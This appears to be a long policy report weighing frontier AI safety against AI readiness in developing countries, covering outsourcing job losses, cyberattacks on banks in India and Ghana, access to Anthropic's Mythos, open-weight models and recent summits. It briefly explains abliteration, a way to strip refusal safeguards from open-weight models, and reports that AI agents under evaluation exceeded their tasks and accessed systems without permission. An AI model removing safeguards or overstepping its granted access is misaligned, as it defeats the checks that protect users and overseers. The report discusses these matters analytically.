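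Training is easier to offer because it takes nothing away from employers, but it helps only if jobs are available afterwards. It does not help a moderator who needs counselling or a driver whom an app has suspended by mistake.

Uruguay, a high-income country, and Mexico, a middle-income one, have gone further. A 2025 law in Uruguay gives people who work through digital platforms a minimum rate of pay, limits on working time, accident insurance and the right to bargain collectively. They can also demand a written explanation when software suspends or dismisses them. Mexico requires platforms to explain how customer ratings and other factors affect the work they assign. Both laws deal with harms that a national government can address, though neither would stop a foreign client from replacing a call centre.

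### What could a labour ministry do in two years?

A ministry could begin by requiring large outsourcing firms to report every quarter how many people they hired, how many left and why, and how many vacancies were open to people without experience. This would cost little because the firms already keep payroll records. The ministry could then see whether firms are retraining their staff, as IBPAP says, or hiding job losses behind hiring freezes.

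The ministry could also copy parts of Uruguay's law. A right to a written explanation is a good place to start, because a worker or union can use it without waiting for an inspector. The ministry could also require contractors to provide counselling for moderators and labellers and to limit their time on traumatic material. Clients might move the work to a cheaper country, so neighbouring governments would do better to agree on the same rules.

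Income support is harder, but outsourcing is a practical place to start because many of the employers are formal. A 0.25 percent levy on $40 billion of outsourcing revenue would raise $100 million a year. That could pay $1,000 each to 100,000 people who lost their jobs, with each payment worth about four months' wages for the lowest-paid. The levy would make the country slightly more expensive for foreign clients and would not help informal workers. A ministry could make existing training budgets more useful by basing part of providers' pay on how many trainees found work.

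### The usage data promised in New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, AI companies promised to share data on how people use their models, which could help governments understand the effects on work. The promise has made little visible difference to the evidence so far. In its August report, the World Bank still estimated ChatGPT use from an outside firm's website traffic figures, which badly undercount use in China and may count one person with several devices more than once.

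Useful data would show, for each country and occupation, how often people use AI to help with a task and how often they hand the whole task to it. Companies would have to group the figures to protect privacy, and they would all have to use the same categories so that ministries could compare the figures.

Even then, usage data would miss much of the job loss in outsourcing. If an American bank replaced its call centre in Manila with an AI service, the AI provider would record more use in the United States. The Philippine labour ministry would learn about the lost jobs only from employers in the Philippines.

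## Do frontier risks fall harder on countries with weak institutions?

Some safety researchers answer the charge of neglect by arguing that frontier risk is itself a development problem, because the same attack, outbreak or faulty model does more damage where hospitals lack electricity and courts cannot restrain a government. Poorer countries are often more vulnerable, and recent cyberattacks on banks in Ghana and India support part of this argument. The argument is much more speculative for biological attacks, coups and loss of control. Poorer countries also have fewer digital systems to attack, and familiar problems such as malaria do far more harm than anyone has yet traced to frontier AI.

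### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study disasters often divide risk into three parts. A hazard is the source of danger, such as a criminal group that uses AI to break into banks. Exposure is the people and systems the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, such as a bank's lack of working backups. A simple way to combine them is:

Expected harm = chance of the hazard × number of people exposed × average harm to each

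Vulnerability determines how much each affected person loses. Suppose two countries each face a 20 percent chance this year of an attack that shuts down mobile payments. In each country, 10 million people use the service and lose $2 for every day without it. If the first country restores service in two days, its expected loss is $8 million. If the second takes ten days, its expected loss is $40 million. But if only 2 million people in the second country used mobile payments, its expected loss would also be $8 million.

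Weak institutions mainly raise vulnerability. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) reports that only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the number the World Health Organization considers necessary. Weak institutions can also raise exposure, because a government that cannot inspect what it buys may connect a fragile system to many others, so that one failure spreads to them all.

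Ireri and colleagues use malaria to show that the same hazard can have different results in different places. In 1955 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate the disease, using much the same approach worldwide. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where weak health services still had to treat patients while money went to eradication. In 2021 malaria was the fourth most common cause of death in Africa but was not among the top five on any other continent.

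### When is an AI risk severe?

Ireri and colleagues developed a taxonomy to help researchers decide which AI risks in Africa deserve a safety test. They call harm critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people over several months, or hundreds within weeks. Economic damage is critical if it reaches 5 percent of a country's annual output.

Anthropic and OpenAI set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 percent of Britain's annual output but about 150 percent of Kenya's. The 5 percent rule would lower the threshold to about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. This correction is sensible because a company that looks only for losses in the hundreds of billions could miss one large enough to ruin Kenya.

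The threshold for deaths does not adjust in the same way. If 900 people died over six months in São Tomé and Príncipe, the event would fall below the threshold. Nigeria has about a thousand times as many people, so the same share of its population would be around 900,000.

A severe AI risk must also pass two tests:

- **Amplification:** the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI.
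- **Suddenness:** the harm arrives too quickly for ordinary institutions to cope.

These tests exclude most of the harms that concern supporters of the readiness agenda. Kenya's health insurance algorithm, for example, is an ordinary predictive model, and any overcharging builds up month by month. Ireri and colleagues say slow harms need different methods. They also admit that their taxonomy does not cover entirely new dangers, because they started from known harms and asked whether AI could magnify them. They do not estimate how likely any of these risks is.

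The next step is a threat model, which describes how a danger could arise, whom it could harm and what might stop it. Ireri and colleagues match methods to the conditions African researchers often work in.

| Condition | Suggested method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting | Start from what happened in similar past events, then adjust for AI |
| Few people online | Scenario planning | Imagine several futures, including AI-written rumours that spread by radio or text message |
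| Few AI specialists | Structured expert elicitation | AI experts estimate what a model can do, and local experts estimate the consequences |
| Weak state capacity | System-theoretic process analysis | Look for points where people or institutions could lose control of a system |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine methods and include local grievances and outside support for armed groups |

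The method for weak states is the most useful for institutional readiness. Suppose a clinic uses AI to recommend treatments and relies on a nurse to catch its mistakes. An analyst would ask what happens when the internet fails, the nurse has 80 patients, or nobody answers at the district hospital. If the nurse often cannot check the advice, the clinic needs a system that can stop safely without her.

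Ireri and colleagues also concluded that Africa probably does not have its own forms of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. Developers everywhere use similar mathematics and model designs, so a model that exploits a badly chosen goal could do so in Lagos or London. But African languages and working conditions may differ from those in a model's training, which can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. Local testing is therefore useful to people everywhere, although the developer would usually have to fix the faults.

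### The case for attention to highly capable AI

In 2024, Abungu and colleagues expected that within five to ten years AI systems would match or outperform people at economically valuable work. They warn of six dangers for the Global South: loss of the income that countries earn from cheap labour, deadlier wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, mass manipulation, greater dominance of Western culture, and mass death caused by misaligned AI.

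Their argument about war does not depend on armed groups building advanced AI themselves. Foreign governments already supply drones and other weapons to groups they favour, and commercial products can end up in wars. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, so the technology would have many possible users. AI could also let groups carry out attacks with fewer trained people.

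The argument about manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. They also cite evidence that less educated people are more likely to believe false information. But people can trust AI to translate a letter without trusting its political advice, and neither finding measures whether AI changes how anyone votes.

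Abungu and colleagues think domestic rules would offer limited protection because people could use foreign AI services despite a national ban. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to influence the companies and countries that develop it. Their argument is a good reason to take part in frontier governance, but a government can still protect its banks and hospitals from people who misuse a foreign model it cannot block.

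### Does resilience in rich countries protect poorer ones?

Resilience is a society's ability to avoid, withstand and repair harm. A company might decide that a somewhat dangerous model is safe enough to release because banks, hospitals and police in its main markets can cope. One argument against this reasoning is that people could use the model almost anywhere, and most developing countries will not have comparable protections by 2030.

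The premise that harm can cross borders is strong, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. A company that runs a model as a service can at least watch for misuse and close accounts, but an attacker with access in one country can still target another.

The premise that protections spread slowly is only partly true. Airports around the world adopted similar security measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a software company can send the same security update to London and Accra. But someone still has to install the update, and delivering a new vaccine requires nurses and cold storage.

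The 2030 deadline is a guess, and it is the same for very different countries. India could probably build many of these protections by then, while the Democratic Republic of Congo would find it much harder. The argument gives companies good reason to consider harm in poorer countries before releasing a model. It does not show that they should withhold every risky model, because doing so may also deprive those countries of useful medical or farming services.

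### Would AI-assisted coups come first in importing countries?

People who seize power usually need soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse to help. AI could make a small group less dependent on them by taking over some surveillance, planning and propaganda. One forecast is that this will happen first in countries that import AI, because they have weaker checks on power and limited control over the supplier. A foreign company or government might also help the plotters in return for minerals or political support.

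The United Fruit Company lobbied for the American-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents, which Huawei denied. These precedents suggest that foreign companies can have both a motive and an opportunity to help people take or keep power, but neither shows that frontier AI would decide whether a coup succeeded.

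Coups were already more common in poorer countries, so the forecast could come true even if AI made little difference. The amplification test helps here because it depends on whether the plotters would have failed without frontier AI. In a country with few digital services, control of an army unit may matter much more than access to a model. A foreign supplier could also cut off the plotters' access, unless they were using an open-weight model.

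A more likely danger is that a government already in power uses AI to stay there. Such a government has the police, identity records and telephone data that plotters would have to capture. Abungu and colleagues cite concerns about AI-powered surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Many countries also lack data-protection laws or do not enforce them, and people may have little chance of stopping the surveillance if the courts are corrupt.

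### Cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and governments

India has the clearest recent evidence of AI-assisted attacks on financial firms in a developing country. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes warnings from CERT-In, India's cyber incident response team, about attackers who caused unauthorised payments at financial firms and at companies that support government-linked payments. In one campaign, AI tools cut the time between entry and final damage from days to a few hours. A team that checks for problems only the next morning would find such an attack after the damage was done.

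CERT-In did not disclose the total loss or identify the attackers. It also found that AI-driven tools were being used to attack government, academic and research organisations. Separately, it reported that AI agents being researched and evaluated had gone beyond their assigned tasks and accessed systems without permission. This is a limited example of loss of control, a danger that can otherwise seem remote from a national cyber team's work.

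In Ghana, mobile apps and other digital services at several banks failed on 27 November 2026, leaving many customers unable to reach their money. The central bank temporarily lowered transaction limits, told banks to stay open longer, and directed customers to branches, cash machines and agents. It found no sign that anyone had compromised deposits, according to Graphic Online's *'Deposits not compromised'*. Some banks had told customers the cause was system maintenance.

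The governor, Johnson Asiama, spoke of "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents work together. But *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, notes that the central bank did not confirm that the attackers had used AI. Even if they did use AI agents, they may not have needed frontier models.

Ghana's losses from cyber incidents rose sharply before the November attacks. The Cyber Security Authority recorded 4,938 incidents and losses of 209.7 million cedis between January and September 2026, compared with 4,604 incidents and 22.5 million cedis in 2025, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026). The average loss per incident rose almost ninefold. A few large thefts could explain much of that increase, and the figures do not separate AI-assisted attacks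 from others.

These losses are serious but far below Ireri and colleagues' threshold of 5 percent of annual output. Ghana's economy produces more than a trillion cedis a year, so 5 percent would be over 50 billion, more than 200 times the recorded losses. The banking attacks in both countries support the claim that institutions matter, but they do not show that frontier AI has yet caused a national catastrophe.

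Ghana's response also shows that a developing country can improve its defences quickly. Graphic Online's *'Agent swarm'* reports that the central bank set up a 24-hour emergency team and expanded its security centre to cover about 900 institutions. It is not yet clear whether the team can stop or contain the next attack.

Poorer countries start with weaker cybersecurity. According to the New Statesman's *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), 77 percent of the developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12 percent of high-income countries. The first figure covers only the highest-risk developing economies, so the gap between all developing and all high-income countries may be smaller.

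The recent hospital cases come from richer places and are weaker evidence about AI. In October a cybersecurity incident forced the University of New Mexico's health system to divert ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics (SecurityWeek, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*, 2026). In November a suspected ransomware attack halted surgeries and some cancer treatment in Guadeloupe, and it was unclear who was responsible (Antoniuk, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, 2026). The French cybersecurity agency is investigating because Guadeloupe is part of France. A small independent island might have to look abroad for such help.

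### Disease, elections and language

Concern about biological risk is based on countries' vulnerability and on what future models might be able to do. Several companies already consider the risk serious enough to need safeguards. If somebody released a dangerous pathogen, a country with few health workers and laboratories would probably take longer to notice the outbreak.

Delay matters because an outbreak can grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, 100 cases become 1,600 after 20 days. Disease surveillance, meaning the routine collection and investigation of health reports, could save those 20 days whether the disease came from a laboratory or an animal. It would be useful even if AI added no risk, because Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year.

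There is less evidence about elections. Ireri and colleagues warn that AI could produce messages that inflame ethnic or political tensions, and that these could spread offline through radio, text messages or conversation. In Myanmar, social media spread hate speech and worsened violence before generative AI was widely available. That makes the danger credible, but also shows that it may not require AI. Researchers would have to show that AI-made messages changed turnout, votes or violence more than ordinary propaganda would have.

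It is easier to test whether models are less safe in some languages, as a joint exercise led by Singapore did in 2025. Ireri and colleagues want tests to include people who mix languages in one conversation and users with unreliable connections. A model could pass a test that uses clean translations and still fail under those conditions.

### How strong are the objections?

Most of the largest dangers from frontier AI are still forecasts. A health minister with money for one programme could reasonably put malaria first, which kills more than 500,000 people a year in Africa. If frontier AI created a 1 percent annual chance of a disaster that killed 100,000 people there, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. Expected deaths are not the only consideration, because the disaster could also destroy institutions that would take decades to rebuild. But frontier risk would need to be much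 more likely, much larger or unusually cheap to reduce before it deserved most of the minister's budget.

Criminals may also prefer richer victims. Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* identifies American health care as the worst affected. This weakens the claim that poorer countries face the most attacks, but not the claim that each successful attack could do them more harm. But AI may make attacks cheap enough for smaller targets to be worthwhile. In The New Statesman's *AI agents launch low-cost cyberattacks against financial systems* (2026), Saqib Nasir, who runs a payments company in Ghana, says an attacker can run an AI agent for $200 a month.

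Low digitisation gives some protection. More than 100 Romanian hospitals disconnected from the internet after a ransomware attack, worked with pencil and paper, and avoided deaths, according to El Mostrador's *Cómo un país europeo consiguió derrotar ciberataque contra sus hospitales* (2026). A clinic that already uses paper would be less disrupted by such an attack. But this protection can disappear within a few years, and courts and emergency services rarely improve that quickly. In Myanmar, fewer than 1 percent of people used the internet in 2011, and about 44 percent did by 2020.

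### Protections worth having either way

Uncertainty about frontier risk matters less for protections that would be useful without it.

| Protection | Use against frontier risk | Use without it |
|---|---|---|
| Backups and paper procedures | Keep services running during an AI-assisted attack | Power cuts, broken equipment and ordinary ransomware |
| Cyber incident teams | Contain fast attacks and warn other institutions | Fraud and accidental outages |
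| Disease surveillance | Detect a deliberately released disease sooner | Natural outbreaks |
| Independent courts | Stop unlawful AI surveillance | Wrongful arrests and welfare decisions |

Backups are probably the easiest place to start. A hospital can keep a copy of its essential records away from its main network and practise restoring it twice a year. It can also make sure staff know how to admit patients and order medicines on paper.

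Courts are the hardest to improve because a government has to fund judges who may rule against it. They can also be too slow to respond to an attack that lasts a few hours, but they are useful for restraining officials over months and years.

Tombe and Kilungu argue in *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, that global governance alone is not enough and that African countries need stronger national and regional responses. Such responses are a practical place to begin. They would limit the damage from a dangerous model but do little to stop a company in California or Hangzhou from releasing it.

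## Where do the two agendas conflict?

Safety measures that a country applies to its own systems often help its development. Conflicts arise mainly when companies or governments elsewhere withhold a model, because the people who decide bear little of the harm. Of five possible conflicts, the most serious today is over models with strong cyber abilities, which few defenders in poorer countries can use. Conflicts over open-weight models and the limited number of officials are real but narrower. Slower AI development and compliance rules need not hurt poorer countries much, though badly designed versions of either would.

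### The "false dichotomy" thesis

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)*, call the choice between safety and development a "false dichotomy". They argue that many safety measures are prerequisites for lasting development. Wiaterek, Adan and colleagues support this argument in a longer commentary, using examples from older technologies.

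The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on a nuclear power plant at Bataan that never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues use the plant to show what can happen when planners ignore local risks such as natural hazards and a shortage of engineers. They contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's training and infrastructure programmes for countries adopting nuclear technology, which include safety standards. They credit strong security and institutional backing with persuading people in Kenya to trust the mobile-money service M-PESA. They also praise India for promoting safeguards in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that governments use for services such as identification and payments.

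Neglecting safety can be expensive. Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost of the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica at about 2.4 percent of the country's annual output. But their examples do not all clearly support the thesis. After the Bataan nuclear plant was built, the Philippine government had to choose between electricity and safety, and it mothballed the plant in 1986. Kenya's central bank let M-PESA launch in 2007, four years before the country had a law on payment systems, so M-PESA is better evidence for building a secure product than for writing detailed rules first.

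In each example, the country that took precautions, or failed to, also experienced the results. The thesis needs testing on cases where a foreign company or government withholds a technology to prevent harm elsewhere, and none of the examples is of that kind.

### Would a slower frontier hold poorer countries back?

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal on 21 September 2026. Twenty-two leaders backed it at the start, including the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Moldova. No American or Chinese leader did. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they ask for:

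- mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks
- common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region
- work towards an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

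The leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits, and they do not ask for a pause. Their proposals would delay a model for as long as testing took, or longer if it failed. Others go further, as the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports. A moratorium on training new frontier models would leave existing services running, while a moratorium on using frontier models would take away tools that clinics and businesses already have.

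A rough calculation shows what a delay might cost. Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, and the next generation of models would add 0.2 percent to that. A one-year delay would cost it $200 million. If the delay also reduced the risk of a disaster that would cost 5 percent of annual output, or $5 billion, the country would break even when:

Reduction in risk = benefit lost ÷ damage avoided = 0.2 billion ÷ 5 billion = 4 percentage points

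If few people in the country used AI and the benefit lost was only $20 million, reducing the risk by 0.4 points would be enough to justify a delay. Nobody knows how much a delay would reduce the risk. But countries where hardly anyone uses today's models probably lose less from waiting for better ones, and could gain more from spreading the models that already exist.

Call-centre workers in Manila might welcome the delay, because it would give their employers and government longer to adapt. It would hurt others, including patients who need a better diagnostic tool and businesses waiting for prices to fall.

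Pakistan's worry that a few countries or companies might use a slowdown to control access is more serious. Access can disappear quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order cited national security, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. DW reported that Fable 5 had been widely available to the public since its release three days earlier.

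The US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models restricted who could use them but did not stop the company from training new ones. It therefore differs from a pause in development, although Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that the "pause" safety experts had long wanted might have come from the White House. A slowdown in development would at least delay the danger along with the benefits, whereas an order like this one takes the benefits from foreigners while the company can keep developing more dangerous systems.

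A slowdown that applies to everyone conflicts only moderately with development, but one that applies only to foreigners conflicts with it directly. Governments could reduce the harm by applying the same limits at home and abroad, leaving existing models available and publishing the conditions for lifting the limits. A global slowdown would also be hard to verify. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

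### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are often the cheapest way for a company or ministry to adapt AI to a local language or service. They are also the hardest to control, because people can remove their safeguards. In one technique, called abliteration, a user compares a model's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it answers one, then alters the parameters to suppress the pattern linked to refusal. This takes far less computing power than training a new model.

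The main recent diplomatic text on frontier safety deals with this problem cautiously. On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration, usually called the Paris Call, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers acknowledge both the danger of abliteration and the importance of preserving open-weight development for "research, innovation and safety purposes". The signatories include Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which depend heavily on open models and so were unlikely to accept a ban.

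The harm to poorer countries from limits on AI models would depend on which models the limits covered. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At one byte each, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes, which a good laptop can provide. Few organisations in Africa could run the larger model on their own equipment, so a limit on models of that size would not affect most local adaptation.

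That may not last, because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models, and a limit based on dangerous abilities could eventually cover one that runs on a laptop. A Kenyan company that only wants to answer farmers' questions would lose a useful model because others could misuse it. It might turn to a Chinese model, since China has not signed the Paris Call. The limit would then reduce the company's choice of models while making the world little safer.

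The conflict is therefore narrow for now but likely to grow. Developers could reduce it by removing material on dangerous subjects, such as making pathogens, from an open model's training data. Abliteration makes a model less likely to refuse requests, but it cannot add knowledge that was missing from the training data. Developers could also offer a new model as a service first and release the weights only after outside tests.

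### Who could use Mythos?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can find unknown flaws in software, which helps both banks repairing their systems and criminals trying to break into them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it wanted defenders to benefit first because similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

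| Date in 2026 | Who had access, or a promise of it |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations, including the American bank JPMorgan |
| Late April | British banks, though reports conflict on whether they received it |
| End of May | Japan's three largest banks, according to what officials had told them |
| Early June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |

Starling Insights reported that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup also had early access. Computer Weekly reported that British banks received the model at the end of April, but six weeks after the promise, MEXC reported that it had not arrived.

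The June expansion reached few developing countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the Financial Times's list of 14 countries. India is the only developing country on it, and no African or Latin American country appears. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic gave the total as more than 15. Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, would also get access.

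Access was therefore not based on vulnerability, which the International Monetary Fund considers greater in emerging and developing economies, according to Channel Africa. But rich countries also worried about being excluded. Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, The Next Web reported, because European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had the model.

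Organisations without access still benefit from Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Customers in poorer countries can get the repairs through ordinary security updates. But these updates don't fix flaws in a payroll system that a local contractor wrote for one ministry, or in a bank's own mobile app.

Updates also endanger anyone slow to install them, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw that was fixed. If attackers need three days to do this, a bank that updates in two days is safe from that attack, but a hospital that takes 30 days is exposed for 27. AI could shorten the time attackers need, so a programme that makes most users safer could leave the slowest ones in more danger for a while.

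Giving everyone the model would be risky too. Suppose 200 organisations each have a 0.1 percent chance a year of letting a criminal use their access. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Adding 100 equally careful organisations raises it to 26 percent. Adding 100 that each have a 1 percent chance raises it to about 70 percent. Anthropic had a good reason to make new partners meet security requirements, but the organisations that most need help will find them hardest to meet.

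Restricting access to the model creates the clearest of the five conflicts, because defenders in poorer countries lose a tool they could use now, while other people get most of the extra safety. A trusted team could reduce the conflict by running the model on a bank's software and returning only a list of flaws, so that the bank never controlled the tool. The bank would have to trust the team with its code and employ people who could fix the flaws. Anthropic could also publish its access requirements and judge applicants on their security instead of their nationality. But the June order on Mythos 5 showed that the company does not have final authority over foreign access.

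### Testing rules, small regulators and small firms

According to the Government of the Netherlands, nine governments signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Only Sierra Leone is a low- or middle-income country. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of tests and results. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models they control. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and that CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

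Governments could give the Paris principles more force by making them a condition of selling models in their markets. The EU's AI Act already does something similar by imposing duties on providers of the most advanced models sold there, and the EU's code of practice describes one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires a company to assess and manage serious risks before it releases such a model in the EU.

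Market access gives a small country much less bargaining power than it gives the EU. Suppose a separate test for Sierra Leone cost a company $500,000, and the company expected to earn $200,000 there each year. It might stay away. The same test would hardly affect its plans for the EU, where it could earn hundreds of millions.

A small regulator would also struggle to run the test. Chatham House finds that regulatory agencies generally cannot hire enough technical staff to match the companies. Britain's initial funding for its safety institute was less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

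The Paris Call allows a way around both problems because it refers to standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". Sierra Leone could accept a British test result and add a cheap check of how the model handled Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. It would save money and keep the company in its market, but it would rely on British judgements about acceptable risk. Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, suggest a similar approach in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). They want a common safety baseline, built from existing frameworks, that each country could adapt. They also propose that small groups of countries test AI products together under supervision, as some financial regulators already do.

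Rules that cover only the largest models pose little threat to small firms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter covers duties for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Paris Call is less precise, making all actors responsible according to their role and calling for compliance throughout a model's life. If a government decided that this included local adaptation, a start-up in Freetown might need paperwork that only a large company could afford, which would give large companies another advantage.

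Frontier testing rules conflict with development mainly because the rules are poorly drafted. A high threshold for testing and shared test results would remove most of the burden, though a shared test would still be little help in judging whether a welfare office used the model properly.

### A small ministry's calendar

Competition for specialists is harder to avoid, because a specialist cannot work on both agendas at the same time. Leaders launched the Call for Control on 21 September, the UN Security Council discussed AI two days later, and the Paris meeting and the Bridgetown summit followed in November. The second Global Dialogue is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, and an AI summit for June in Geneva. Jahangir and Hendrix add that Japan wants to host another summit as soon as it can, and Britain plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency.

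Suppose a ministry has two AI specialists who each work 220 days a year. If both spend 15 days preparing for, travelling to and reporting on each of four meetings, they use 120 of their 440 days, or 27 percent, which they could have spent checking contracts or answering complaints. A ministry with 40 specialists could send the same delegation using less than 1.5 percent of its specialists' time.

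Officials at these meetings do not always have to choose one agenda over the other. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish government came away from Bridgetown with the message that AI development needs good governance and that countries should share its benefits more evenly. Officials face a sharper conflict between diplomacy on any AI subject and work in their own countries.

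Finlay and Bogantes Zamora recommend a trust fund to help poorer participants attend, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. This would address exclusion, but it could worsen the shortage of time if it paid a country's only specialist to travel more often. Sending one delegate for several neighbouring countries, or holding fewer meetings, would save more time. But sharing a delegate would require governments to let somebody else speak for them, which could be difficult for neighbours with interests as different as India's and Pakistan's.

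### Do both agendas lose to competitiveness?

A different view is that a third agenda, national competitiveness, takes priority over both safety and readiness. In France, for example, Macron's office, the Élysée, published its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), on leadership and competitiveness, three weeks after the Paris Call. The next day, Euronews' *Sommet des Tech Creators à Paris* (2026) reported that eight European groups were joining forces to "win the AI race".

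Chatham House's evidence on safety rules is more useful than the two declarations, which do not show whether one agenda matters more than the other. France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general models, citing competitiveness. The American government has tried to shield its industry from regulation, also citing economic reasons.

The evidence on readiness is weaker. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that linked AI to sustainable development (Torchio, 2025, *The Paris Summit*). But Britain objected partly because the text said too little about national security, so competitiveness alone does not explain its refusal. Britain later signed the Paris Call. Aid cuts have hurt readiness work directly, but they had other causes as well.

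Fear of dependence may strengthen the competitiveness agenda. Uppsala University (2026) warns in a memo that countries relying on foreign frontier models could lose access if a supplier's government withholds them. The university proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own models. Such a partnership could protect Canada or France from another order like the one in June, but a low-income country with little to contribute might only exchange one foreign supplier for another.

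Competition can also help poorer countries by making models cheaper and giving rival powers a reason to finance data centres, but it gives those powers little reason to pay for a tribunal that hears welfare complaints. The competitiveness argument therefore explains weak frontier rules well, unequal access fairly well, and the shortage of inspectors poorly. If protecting AI companies were the main obstacle, countries without AI companies would find it easier to set up strong inspectorates. Most of these countries have not done so, although some may hold back because they fear losing foreign investment.

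## What could be built that serves both agendas?

Barbados and the United Nations held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, the clearest attempt so far to join the two agendas. It produced a call for investment and several proposals that governments have yet to take up. Local-language testing and shared incident response look the most promising of the institutions that might serve both agendas, because small countries can start on both now and split the expensive parts. Contract rights would protect a government from systems it buys, but not from systems other people use against it. Labour-market monitoring helps mainly with readiness.

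### What came out of Bridgetown

*古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told them that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

Before the summit, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that the organisers did not plan to negotiate a text. The summit did issue the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The article mentions no sum, deadline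 or recipient. The other ideas came from speakers or from the discussions.

| Idea | Who put it forward | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| More investment in AI capacity in the Global South | The summit, in its Call to Action | Issued, but not binding |
| A multilateral risk management framework within a year | Guterres | A request to UN members |
| An international initiative to keep frontier models under human control | Participants, according to Mottley | A request for support |
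| Shared regional pools of computing power | Participants | A proposal |
| A buyer's power to cut off a model | Mottley | Her own position |
| Market access only for companies that accept the Paris Call's principles | Macron, by video | His own position |

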